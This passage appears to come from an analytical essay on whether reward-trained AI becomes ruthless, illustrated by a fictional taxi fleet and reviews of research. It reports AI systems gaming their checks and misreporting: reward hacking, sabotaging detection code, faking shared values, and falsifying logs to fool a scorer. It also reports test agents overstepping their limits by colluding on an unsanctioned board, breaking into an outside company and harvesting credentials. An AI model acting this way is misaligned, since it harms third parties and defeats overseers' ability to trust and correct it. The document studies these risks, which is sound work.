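This conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent has to form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and plan sensibly under uncertainty, which includes seeing the value of a test. It must have no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers prefer, and it must lose little by running the test. For the outcome to be a catastrophe, the agent must also be able to defeat people who try to take back their camera.

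The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Cohen and his co-authors describe an agent that already plans to get as much future reward as possible, while Turner denies that training has to produce one. So they disagree about whether a reward-trained policy turns into a reward-seeking planner as it becomes more capable.

Training might produce a system that pursues the score, because knowing how the scorer works helps a system to score well. In his essay on AI aims, Karnofsky compares a system that learns to answer questions honestly with one that learns to give the answers its human judge will believe. Both do equally well when the judge is right, but the second does better when the judge is wrong. If supervisors grade the fleet's replies to complaints and misjudge three in a hundred, a policy that always treats complainants properly gets top marks for 97, while a policy that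 aims to please supervisors could get them for all 100. The company could have a panel re-examine some of the replies, but then training would favour whatever pleases the panel.

This creates some pressure in training towards a system that models its supervisor, but it is unclear how strong that pressure is. A difference of three marks in a hundred may not be enough to replace a simple habit of treating people properly with a model of what supervisors miss, particularly if the system learned the habit first.

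### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

A system can also learn a goal that is neither the reward nor what the designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for getting the coin. The game generated levels at random, but during training the coin was always at the far right end.

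The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin somewhere else. It still jumped over pits and dodged monsters well, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It sometimes picked up the coin, but only because the coin was in its way. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, so the agent could not have learned from the reward which one its designers meant.

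The agent kept its skill on the new levels but used it for the wrong purpose, which is what *goal misgeneralisation* means. If it had become incompetent, it would have fallen into the first pit. The reward function was correct, so better reward design would not have helped, but varying the training levels did. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of them, the agent became much better at going for the coin.

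Another of their games is a closer parallel to the argument about instrumental goals. The agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had more chests than keys, so every key was worth having. On test levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could never use. An AI that learned to run a fleet in a growing city, where more cars always meant a better score, might also keep acquiring cars after it had enough.

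Suppose the company trains its fleet on a million simulated trips in which every good trip gets five stars and every bad one gets fewer. The training record cannot show whether the AI learned to pursue good trips or high ratings, because both goals would have produced identical behaviour. To find out, the managers would have to look at trips where good driving gets a low rating. For instance, a passenger in a hurry might give two stars to a car that pulled over for an ambulance. The AI might also have learned another goal, such as a preference for quiet passengers on short trips.

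Adding trips on which stars don't match good service to the training, as CoinRun seems to suggest, would help only if someone scored those trips by how good they really were. The company used stars to avoid making that judgement. CoinRun rewarded the AI for getting the coin, which was what the designers wanted, but the fleet's AI is rewarded for stars. If the company adds 20,000 trips on which stars and good service differ and still rewards stars, it will teach the AI to prefer stars. The managers were better off when the two always coincided, because the AI then had at least some chance of learning to value a good trip.

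### The case that reinforcement learning makes ruthless agents

In a more pessimistic argument, exactly which goal the AI learns is secondary. The argument concerns systems that become competent through reinforcement learning or by searching through plans. Developers write such a system's reward as computer code, and the algorithm finds whatever makes the code return a high number. Nobody knows how to write code that represents human welfare in the real world and would still lead to good outcomes if a very capable system maximised it. So the better these algorithms work, the more readily the resulting agents will hurt people when doing so increases the reward.

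Game-playing programs already fit this description. A program that learned noughts and crosses by trial and error values only winning, and would not give up a game to save a life. No one minds, because the program cannot affect anything outside the game and its programmers can block each trick as they find it. On this argument, such programs have been safe because they were weak, so a company that sells an AI on its ability to make inventive plans in a real city cannot rely on the same protection.

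Turner's point doesn't settle this, because an agent that doesn't literally maximise reward might turn out to be pleasant but could still be ruthless. An agent is ruthless if it lacks any concern for people in their own right, and it can lack that concern even if it makes mistakes, contradicts itself and pursues something its designers never rewarded.

Similar objections apply to three more specific hopes. Developers want systems that can carry out long and difficult projects, so if the trained AI doesn't want anything, they will probably keep working until a later version has lasting goals. The AI may want a mixture of things, but a system that wants paperclips, staples and envelopes is no safer than one that wants only paperclips. Or it may happen to be kind early in training, earn reward for it and become kinder, but a wish to see the supervisor smile would fit the reward better than a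 wish to be kind, because the smile is easier to recognise, comes right before the reward and goes with it more reliably.

A penalty may also have no effect on training if nothing ever triggers it. Many systems learn from experience to estimate how good an outcome is. If the fleet's formula had a huge penalty for killing someone, but no simulated car ever killed anyone, those estimates would not reflect the penalty. The AI would then choose among real plans as though the penalty did not exist.

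Humans are a difficult case for the argument. On the same account, human brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and planning, yet most people are not ruthless. The suggested explanation is that evolution gave people unusual inner rewards that produce compassion, and researchers don't yet know how to write such a reward. The claim therefore depends on a current gap in knowledge. A solution may well exist, and the argument doesn't imply that every such system must be a disaster.

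It also excludes most of what today's language models do, since they learned most of their behaviour by imitating text that people wrote. On this account, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming problems, pushes these models somewhat towards ruthlessness but explains only a small part of what they do. That estimate is disputable, and developers can change how much of a model's behaviour comes from each kind of training.

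The argument applies most strongly to a fleet AI that learned everything by trial and error in a simulator and was then given authority over prices, records and letters to officials. Its weakest step is the inference that an agent will lack concern for people because its reward contains none. The CoinRun experiments showed that agents can acquire goals their reward never specified. Those goals need not be bad, especially if the agent began by copying people who cared about cyclists.

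### Why taxis trained on stars are not already terrible

A reward usually fits many different goals, which is why an agent's starting point matters so much. *How likely are malign priors over objectives*, an unfinished essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that many predictions of AI catastrophe rest on an assumption about a *prior*, which is how likely a system is to have each possible goal before its training score is taken into account. The prior is malign if most of the probability goes to goals that deception and disaster would help achieve.

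The essay collects six arguments for a malign prior but finds none of them conclusive. They include the claims that harmful goals are numerous, that harmful goals may be simpler to represent than good ones, and that evolution produced people who don't share its "goal". The essay objects to the comparison with evolution, for example, because nobody can identify evolution's "goal" without specifying the alternatives it had to select from.

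Self-driving taxis make a good test of the argument from numbers. Suppose a developer started with a taxi that drove randomly and rewarded it only for passengers' star ratings. The taxi could earn five stars by driving well, but it could also speed for passengers who are late, avoid districts where people rate harshly, offer discounts for good reviews or nag passengers until they give in. There are far more bad ways to earn stars than good ones. If that difference in number determined what a system learns, this method would produce an awful taxi long before anyone had an AI clever enough to deceive its makers.

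The company could try to fix the taxi by adding penalties for speeding, refusing fares and every form of cheating it could think of. That would take far more work than ordinary reinforcement learning, and it would probably fail anyway if the number of possible goals really determined which one the system learned. *How likely are malign priors over objectives* notes that in practice nobody builds self-driving cars like this. Developers start with a car that already drives fairly well, and can then tune it for better ratings within limits.

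Good starting tendencies are apparently enough to prevent crude cheating. So anyone who predicts that a more capable AI will deceive its makers, on the grounds that deceptive goals are so numerous, needs to explain why those tendencies would fail to prevent sophisticated cheating.

One reply is that optimists bear the burden of proof. If a harmful strategy would score higher, and training is good at finding what scores higher, then an optimist has to believe that the system's starting tendencies oppose the strategy so strongly that training never reaches it. Not knowing what those tendencies are is no evidence that they are good. The optimist can answer that training may well find the harmful strategy and still not adopt it, if the gain in score is too small to outweigh the starting tendencies.

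The disagreement is partly about quantities, and for one common method the arithmetic is known. When engineers adjust an imitator by reward, they often subtract a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The policy that does best under this rule is

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability that the original imitator follows plan $x$, $R(x)$ is the plan's score, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the fleet's imitator is 10,000 times as likely to follow plan A, the better driving, as to follow plan B, which refuses passengers and pads times. Suppose the same is true of plan A and plan C, which obstructs rivals and hides crashes. Their scores were 8.8, 12.9 and 26.

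With $\beta = 1$, plan B's extra 4.1 points multiply its odds against plan A by about 60, but the original leaning still keeps plan A ahead by about 166 to 1. Plan C's extra 17.2 points multiply its odds by about 30 million, which puts it ahead of plan A by about 3,000 to 1. With a stronger penalty, $\beta = 5$, plan A would stay ahead of plan C by about 320 to 1.

So good starting tendencies can withstand a small temptation but give way to a large one, which means both sides of the argument are partly right. The calculation assumes that training finds the best policy under the rule, which it may not. If plan C never comes up in training, no reward can strengthen it directly. But giving the AI more powers also widens the range of scores it can reach, so the company may need a stronger penalty than the one that worked for driving.

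A later dispute was about whether to count goals at all. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses at length the argument that an AI with almost any long-term goal could behave well in training to gain power afterwards, whereas only a narrow set of goals would lead it to behave well sincerely. Critics replied that the same reasoning would show that machine learning can't work.

Suppose a program must sort situations into safe and unsafe using ten yes-or-no features. There are 1,024 possible situations, and the program trains on 1,000 of them. The other 24 can be labelled in about 16.8 million ways. All of these fit the training data perfectly, but only one is entirely correct. If every labelling were equally likely, we would expect the program to do no better than a coin toss on the new cases. Real neural networks often do much better because they are more likely to learn some patterns than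 others. Similarly, in CoinRun, a small number of varied levels was enough to produce something close to coin-seeking, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those levels.

Defenders of the counting argument answered that they had always meant to count the possible settings of a network's internal numbers, not patterns of behaviour. A network has millions or billions of these numbers, and many settings of them produce the same behaviour. Simple behaviour generally corresponds to more settings. This version of the argument avoids the absurdity, but nobody can tell by reflection whether deceptive or sincere goals take up more of the settings that training is likely to reach. *How likely are malign priors over objectives* adds that its author knew of no case in which the length of the computer code needed for a behaviour had successfully predicted what a network would learn.

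### Whether a clever system would know what people meant

An AI able to outwit a city's inspectors would probably also understand that its managers wanted good service. But if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, it could have this accurate belief without being motivated to provide good service.

People often understand a goal without pursuing it. A salesman can know which phone would suit a customer and still sell her the one with the higher commission. Biologists who know that natural selection favoured sex because it leads to children still use contraception, and learning about evolution gives them no reason to stop.

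The planner's program predicts the results of each plan and compares their scores. Neither step checks whether a plan does what the managers intended when they chose the formula. A better understanding of the managers improves the planner's predictions, which helps it write a notice about padded arrival times that they won't question.

Still, the thesis doesn't show that a clever AI will ignore what people meant, and *How likely are malign priors over objectives* finds the thesis too weak to support a malign prior.

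A dispatch program from ten years ago had no standard for a good ride beyond the numbers engineers gave it. A language model has already been trained on millions of complaints, reviews and traffic laws before the company trains it, so it starts with a fairly rich concept of what passengers want. The company's training only has to make that concept guide the model's actions. The company can also give the model instructions in words and let it work out what they imply for cases nobody foresaw.

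Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that hidden bad goals are unlikely because of the order in which a model acquires its abilities. A model would have no reason to fake good behaviour until it had long-term goals and understood its own situation, including that it is in training. Wheaton thinks both are very unlikely to appear while a model is only learning to predict text, and that later training is unlikely to develop abilities in an order that leads to deception. If a model already understands and pursues what its developers want by the time it can plan years ahead, it has no secret goal to protect.

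That argument leaves out what Wheaton calls direct reward optimizers, which manipulate people because manipulation earns reward and have no hidden long-term goal. A fleet AI that pads its arrival times to raise its score may belong in this group. Such a system could be the more likely problem even if Wheaton is right about everything else.

Where the company puts the language model in the system also matters. If the model chooses the actions, its understanding of good service can at least influence them. The company might instead replace star ratings with a language model that reads the record of each trip and gives it a mark, while a separate planner searches for trips with high marks. The planner can then score well by finding whatever the judge overrates. A clever person with years to practise and a bonus for every high mark would probably find wording that earns undeserved high marks,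 and a strong planner might too. Similarly, searching for the picture that a trained image classifier rates most highly tends to produce something no one would recognise. Engineers can penalise plans unlike anything in the training data, but the penalty also rules out some of the inventive plans they wanted the planner to find.

### How present self-driving vehicles learn to drive

The vehicles now on the road are quite different from the fictional fleet. The self-driving truck company Aurora says its Aurora Driver generates a range of possible courses for the truck, ranks them and starts to follow the best (Bagnell, *AI Alignment*, 2024). It repeats this many times a second as new information arrives from its sensors.

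Aurora's planner picks the option with the highest score, but its engineers didn't write most of that score by hand. They collected examples of expert human driving and had the system learn a reward under which the experts' choices are the most probable. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning* because it works backwards from behaviour to a reward. In Aurora's model of decisions, assigning rewards to options is equivalent to assigning them probabilities, so the highest-scoring course the truck picks is also the one an expert would most probably have taken.

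Some requirements don't depend on learning. Aurora builds only options that a real truck could drive, and the ranking enforces fixed rules, such as staying on the roadway and not avoiding one collision by causing another. Bagnell says these rules matter most in rare situations, such as traffic coming the wrong way down a motorway, where expert examples may be missing or wrong. For other rare cases, people label the better choice in virtual tests.

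Such a truck could still go wrong if the learned reward overrated an odd manoeuvre that no expert ever tried, because the ranking would then select it. But the system only proposes courses for the truck to drive, so the error can only affect its driving and could not lead it to, for example, write to the mayor.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, relies more openly on reinforcement learning. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three connected parts: a driver, a simulator and a critic that evaluates driving. The driver practises in the simulator and learns from rewards and penalties. The critic also identifies poor driving on real trips. Waymo generates better alternatives to train on, then tests the improved driver before releasing it. On the road, a separate layer checks the paths the learned model produces.

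Developers add reward because imitation has known limits. Lu, Fu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities for *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). Imitation worked well in ordinary traffic but less well in dangerous situations, which were rare in the recordings. Adding a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road cut failures in the hardest situations by more than 38 per cent. The reward could leave out comfort, manners and making progress because the policy was learning those from people at the same time.

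These systems learn to drive by imitation, adjusted with some planning and some reward. None of the three publications describes one AI that also sets fares, answers complaints and controls the crash record, or that developers train on a company's market share. The cars would therefore be the safest part of the fictional fleet, because they have a great deal of expert behaviour to copy and an error can affect only a few seconds of steering. The office side is harder to protect in the same way. A company could build it from a language model and train it on monthly results, but would have far fewer expert examples of how to treat a rival or a regulator, and some of those would come from companies like Uber and Cruise.

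## Checking the prediction against real systems

If the argument about competence is right, some of its predictions should already be visible. Systems that train or plan for a score should find harmful shortcuts without hostile intent. More capable systems should find more of these shortcuts, or worse ones. Systems that count rewards far into the future should sometimes try to gain resources or keep running.

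Harm alone does not confirm the prediction, since faulty software also does harm. It helps to check whether the harmful behaviour improves the system's score. A fleet that refuses passengers whose trips will run late improves its delay figures, as the argument predicts. If a fleet keeps hitting parked lorries, the cause is probably a fault, because the collisions worsen its crash figures.

### Cars that never merge

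Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the experiment closest to the fictional fleet. They simulated a highway with an on-ramp. Most cars followed a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down as they near the car in front. A policy trained by reinforcement learning set the acceleration of the self-driving cars. It received only the positions and speeds of those cars and their immediate neighbours.

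The researchers wanted short commutes and gentle acceleration, so they made these the true reward. In the proxy, they replaced commute time with the average speed of the traffic, which sounds almost equivalent. Small policies brought their cars onto the highway, slightly slowing the traffic there. Larger policies held their cars still on the ramp. The average speed rose, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to make room for them. But the average commute became much longer, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

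Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If that car merges and everyone then drives at 90 km/h, the average speed is 90. If it stays stopped on the ramp and the others drive at 100, the average is 95. The fleet's plan B, which refuses passengers whose trips are likely to run late, also improves an average by leaving a few people worse off.

Pan and colleagues varied the size of their policies, meaning the number of internal values that training can adjust, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. Past a certain size, the proxy reward rose rapidly and the true reward fell rapidly, an abrupt change they call a phase transition. Anyone who had tested only the smaller policies and extended the trend would have had no warning. The fictional company would be in the same position after a good year with its first AI.

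"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" tested nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: traffic, pandemic restrictions, an arcade flying game, and insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. With five of the proxies, larger policies earned less true reward. The drop was sudden in four of those cases, three of them in traffic.

Two of the five failures are disputable because they depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the larger policy imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It did badly because the true reward also counted the political damage from acting before the public could see the danger. The larger insulin policy reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true reward measured the cost of treatment to a patient short of money. A health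 minister or a doctor might well have preferred the larger policy.

The traffic failures are harder to dispute, but the merging proxy was unusually bad. When Pan and colleagues compared proxy and true rewards over 30 simulated runs at a time, the two usually rose and fell together. The exception was the merging task with speed as a proxy for commute time, where a higher proxy reward tended to go with a lower true reward. A developer who made the same comparison might have caught the problem before training a large policy. It would not have caught every failure, since other proxies failed despite correlating well with the true reward.

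A policy's ability depends on more than its size. In the flying game, training a policy for longer at first raised both the proxy reward and the true reward, then lowered the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues explain this pattern geometrically. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. This result fits the argument less well because the policy did more harm without earning a higher proxy reward.

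Ability sometimes helped. When the researchers rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger policies flew more skilfully and also earned more of the game's ordinary points, which were the true reward. (Some policies instead exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, and scored well by doing nothing.)

Much older programs found shortcuts too. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets every time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the program scored 20 per cent more on average than human players. A program needs very little understanding to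 find such a plan if it can practise often enough. Judging by the merging cars, more capable programs have more shortcuts to choose from.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The boat and the merging cars did something their developers did not want. A system can also do exactly what a company asked for and still harm the company's customers.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) built simulated markets in which a program set each firm's prices and received the firm's profit as its reward. The programs began with no knowledge of the market, had no instructions to cooperate and could not send each other messages. The basic version had two firms, each with 15 possible prices, and the programs could remember only the previous round's prices.

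The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total present and future profit from charging price $a$ after the pair of prices $s$. With 225 possible pairs and 15 prices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updates one of them:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

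Here $\pi$ is the profit from the round, $\delta$ is the discount factor, $s'$ is the new pair of prices, and $\alpha$ sets how far one round can move the estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 20, the round brings a profit of 1.5, and the best entry for the next round is also 20. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.95$, the new estimate is 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (1.5 + 19), or about 20.1.

Calvano and colleagues measured how far the firms' profits moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

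$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

Across a wide range of learning settings, the two programs ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way to monopoly. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, the figure was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

The programs had learned strategies that punished undercutting, although nobody had designed them to. High prices alone did not show this, because the programs might not have learned how many customers they could win by undercutting each other. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded with a cut of its own, and in most cases the price war ended after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money overall more than 95 per cent of the time.

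The horizon made a large difference. When the researchers lowered $\delta$ from 0.95 to 0.35, the gain fell from 85 to 16 per cent. (It rose slightly at even lower values, probably because $\delta$ also affects how quickly the programs learn.)

An invented example shows why patience matters. Suppose two ride companies each earn 10 a week at high fares and 6 at competitive fares, and either can earn 14 for one week by undercutting the other. Undercutting gains 4 immediately, but the price war that follows costs 4 a week. With a weekly discount factor of 0.95, a two-week price war outweighs the gain. With a factor of 0.35, even an endless one does not, because the discounted losses total only about 2.2.

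Economists still disagree about how to interpret such results. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that Q-learning programs can settle on high prices without punishing anyone. A program learns how profitable a price is only by charging it. If every program happens to charge the high price throughout experimentation, none learns that undercutting would be more profitable, so they all stay at that price. The same accident can also lock them into the competitive price. Chica and colleagues call high prices sustained without punishment spurious collusion, as opposed to genuine collusion, in which the threat of punishment keeps prices up.

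Passengers would pay the same fare whether the collusion was genuine or spurious. But spurious collusion is a failure to learn, so only genuine collusion supports the claim that the danger comes from competence. The forced price cuts suggest that much of the collusion in the 2020 study was genuine.

Others doubt that either kind would be common in real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, cites work in which programs that explored enough at random did not collude. In other work, collusion broke down when programs moved to a market they had not trained in. The review also finds little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices.

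Slow learning is another difficulty. In the middle of the range of settings Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. A fleet that changed its fares every 15 minutes would need about 24 years to complete that many rounds. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive prices much faster, though only in some runs.

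Language models may need even less time. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents reached sustained collusion after an average of 195 rounds, or about two days at the same pace. When a Q-learning program replaced one of the agents, sustained collusion did not emerge. Each condition had only ten runs, but if the result holds up, passengers would be at more risk from collusion in a city whose ride companies all rented the same model. In July 2026, *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) still described the threat to the public from such algorithms as a matter of debate.

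### Language models that cheat

A Q-learning program has no representation of what passengers want, so it is unsurprising when its behavior ignores their wishes. Language models represent what people want fairly well, which makes them a better test of whether an intelligent system would do what people meant.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the set-up. The models did this instead of solving the problem, even though they understood the goal. When METR asked about such strategies, they disavowed them and showed that they knew users would not want them.

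Asking for honest work may not be enough to prevent this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) is an overview from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work. It includes a test in which the rate of reward hacking was 80 per cent with the original prompt and 95 per cent when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request did not solve the problem.

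MIRI also recounts a harmless case at OpenAI. A reward model, a program that grades another model's answers, gave higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures. The trained models learned to mention them, and OpenAI used their answers to train newer models, so several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively. Nobody had intended this, and as far as anyone can tell, the models had no desire for it.

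The effect of ability is less clear here than in the traffic task. Using reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason makes them exploit flawed instructions considerably more often, but giving the same model more time to reason raises the rate only slightly. This fits Hägele and colleagues' view that language models act as optimisers only after developers train them to.

So far the evidence is consistent with danger "without malice", but an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, complicates that description. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the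 training had never rewarded. It reasoned about pretending to share its developers' values, and when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

This does not prove that the model wanted to hurt anyone. A simpler explanation is that in the text language models learn from, people who cheat often also lie and sabotage, so rewarding cheating strengthened the other habits too. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, which supports this explanation.

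For the fictional fleet, that would be worse than indifference. An AI that became generally dishonest by padding arrival times might lie to an inspector even when it gained nothing by lying. Engineers who looked only for cheating that benefited the AI would miss such lies. The experiment does not show how likely this is, because the researchers supplied descriptions of the tricks and chose tasks they knew were vulnerable.

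### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI.

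OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 communicated through an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Most of the agents therefore took no part, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in.

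The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness did not provide a way in. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the proof without completing the task. But they believed the scorer would read a record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists learning about the scorer as the most common reason for joining. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or infrastructure and login credentials that the group could share.

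The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its proof, so the first method would have worked. The agents attacked an outside company to get around a check that did not exist, so the incident involved error as well as indifference.

The agents attacked Hugging Face as a stepping stone, in the sense Yudkowsky and Soares describe. They wanted information they thought the company had. METR reports no sign that they wanted to damage it, but they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least a fifth of the agents also showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, but in the cases METR saw, they meant to trick the automated scorer. Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the worst exceptions, an agent submitted a malicious change to a program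 under a misleading description.

Some agents risked failing their tasks, or deliberately ended their runs, so that the others could learn how the scorer behaved, which suggests they were not simply maximising their own scores either. They often had little to lose, because the organisers looked for agents that had little budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves. METR also describes a general inclination to help "peers". One researcher mentioned that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, which might explain this inclination. If so, the agents had carried a useful habit into a situation where it did harm, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right.

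The agents collected credentials, used computing infrastructure that was not theirs, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services, all of which could help with many different tasks. This is fairly direct evidence for the prediction that agents acquire resources as a means to other goals. But the agents that ended their own runs did not preserve themselves. Gallow's analysis allows for this, since an agent that had arranged to pass on its findings could help the group without surviving.

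The investigation covered only the dates that OpenAI set, and the investigators could not question the model behind most of the attack, a research model that OpenAI had since withdrawn. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read them, GPT-5.6 Sol, which itself accounted for about 5 per cent of the attackers' activity. METR warns that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, which may have made their motives look better than they were. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

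### The record of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis provide evidence on the other side. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared the company's cars with human drivers in the same areas. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, the cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, and 85 per cent fewer that involved a suspected serious injury or a death. That distance is too short to draw a conclusion about deaths alone, since American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for each road death.

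Waymo's known failures look mostly like errors. In May 2025 it recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after some of them hit gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed, which no plausible reward would favour. In December 2025 it announced another software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. That case is more ambiguous, because a system rewarded for short trips might learn to pass buses to save time, but Waymo described the problem as a software fault. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 also made an error.

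Waymo's safety record is evidence against the view that capable driving software would routinely sacrifice pedestrians. Waymo has to report crashes to the federal road safety agency, so there is an outside check on the figures. The record is much weaker evidence about the fictional fleet, because the published accounts of how Waymo trains its cars mention no reward for market share. Comparing injuries also would not reveal plan B, since a fleet could refuse every awkward passenger, pad every arrival time and still have an excellent safety record.

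### What staged tests leave open

Most of the evidence of shortcuts comes from games, simulations and tests, which differ from a business in ways that affect the result. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to break into as instructed. METR concludes that such tasks drive agents to look widely for ways to cheat. Companies set fewer impossible tasks, but they do set some. A manager might, for example, tell the fleet's AI to keep the average delay under a minute during a snowstorm.

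The researchers also knew about the gap in the reward before they ran the experiments, so the results show what training can lead to when a gap exists, but not how often companies leave one. Published cases can't be used to estimate that rate either, because unusual failures, such as a boat that catches fire and still wins, get more attention than systems that work as intended.

The simulations also had no courts, regulators or angry customers that could make a harmful plan too expensive, so they do not test the premise that outside pressure fails to stop such plans. Hundreds of agents did go ahead with the attack on Hugging Face, a real company with real defences. But those agents did not risk losing a licence or passengers, as a fleet would.

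Tests can also miss deception. METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the agents' transcripts. All of them were small and easy to spot, but METR acknowledges that more sophisticated falsification would have been harder to detect. Finding only clumsy deception is therefore weak evidence that no skilful deception took place, and it will become weaker as the systems improve.

The table compares the predictions with the evidence for and against them.

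| Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems find harmful shortcuts without hostile intent | Cars held on the ramp; the boat in the lagoon; language models that exploit scoring code; the attack on Hugging Face | Four of nine flawed proxies caused no loss of true reward as policies grew; learning to cheat can lead to sabotage that looks hostile | Strong in tests and simulations, moderate outside them |
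| More capable systems find more or worse shortcuts | Larger policies did worse with five of nine proxies, suddenly with four; training to reason increases exploits | Larger policies did better in one flying game; extra reasoning time has little effect; the boat needed little ability | Moderate |
| A longer horizon makes harmful strategies pay | Patient pricing programs kept 85 per cent of the possible gain from collusion, impatient ones 16 per cent | Some high prices reflect a failure to learn; collusion often breaks down under other conditions | Moderate in simulations, disputed in real markets |
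| Systems pursue resources as a means to a goal | Agents collected credentials, infrastructure and administrator access | One incident, with many impossible tasks and agents that may have learned to collaborate in training | Suggestive |
| Systems try to keep operating | No clear case in these studies | Some agents ended their own runs to help others | Weak |
| A working taxi fleet behaves in these ways | No clear case so far | Far fewer injuries than with human drivers; known failures look mostly like errors | Largely untested, because no known fleet gives one AI the same score and powers |

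## Changing the objective or the design

The managers of the fictional fleet could respond to plan C by changing the formula, by changing how the AI uses it, or by taking away some of the AI's powers. They would probably start with the formula, because editing it takes almost no effort.

### Removing or capping a term

Market share is the obvious term to delete, because it supplies 18 of plan C's 26 points. Without it, plan C scores 8, plan B 6.5, plan A 2 and the current service −0.5. Plan C's lead over plan B falls from 13.1 points to 1.5, and the AI no longer gains anything by booking rides with rivals and cancelling them. The remaining 1.5 points come entirely from hiding crashes, so the lead would disappear if the company took its crash figures from hospitals and insurers.

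But the lead of plan B, which refuses awkward passengers, grows from 4.1 points to 4.5, because plan A had the larger market share and that no longer counts. The formula also stops rewarding the fleet for carrying many people, so a single flawless ride in a month earns the maximum score of 10.

A cap does less damage. If the company counts market share only up to 35 per cent, plan C scores 15, plan B still scores 12.9, and the single ride scores less than either. The AI then has no reason to push its share past 35 per cent, but plan C still scores highest.

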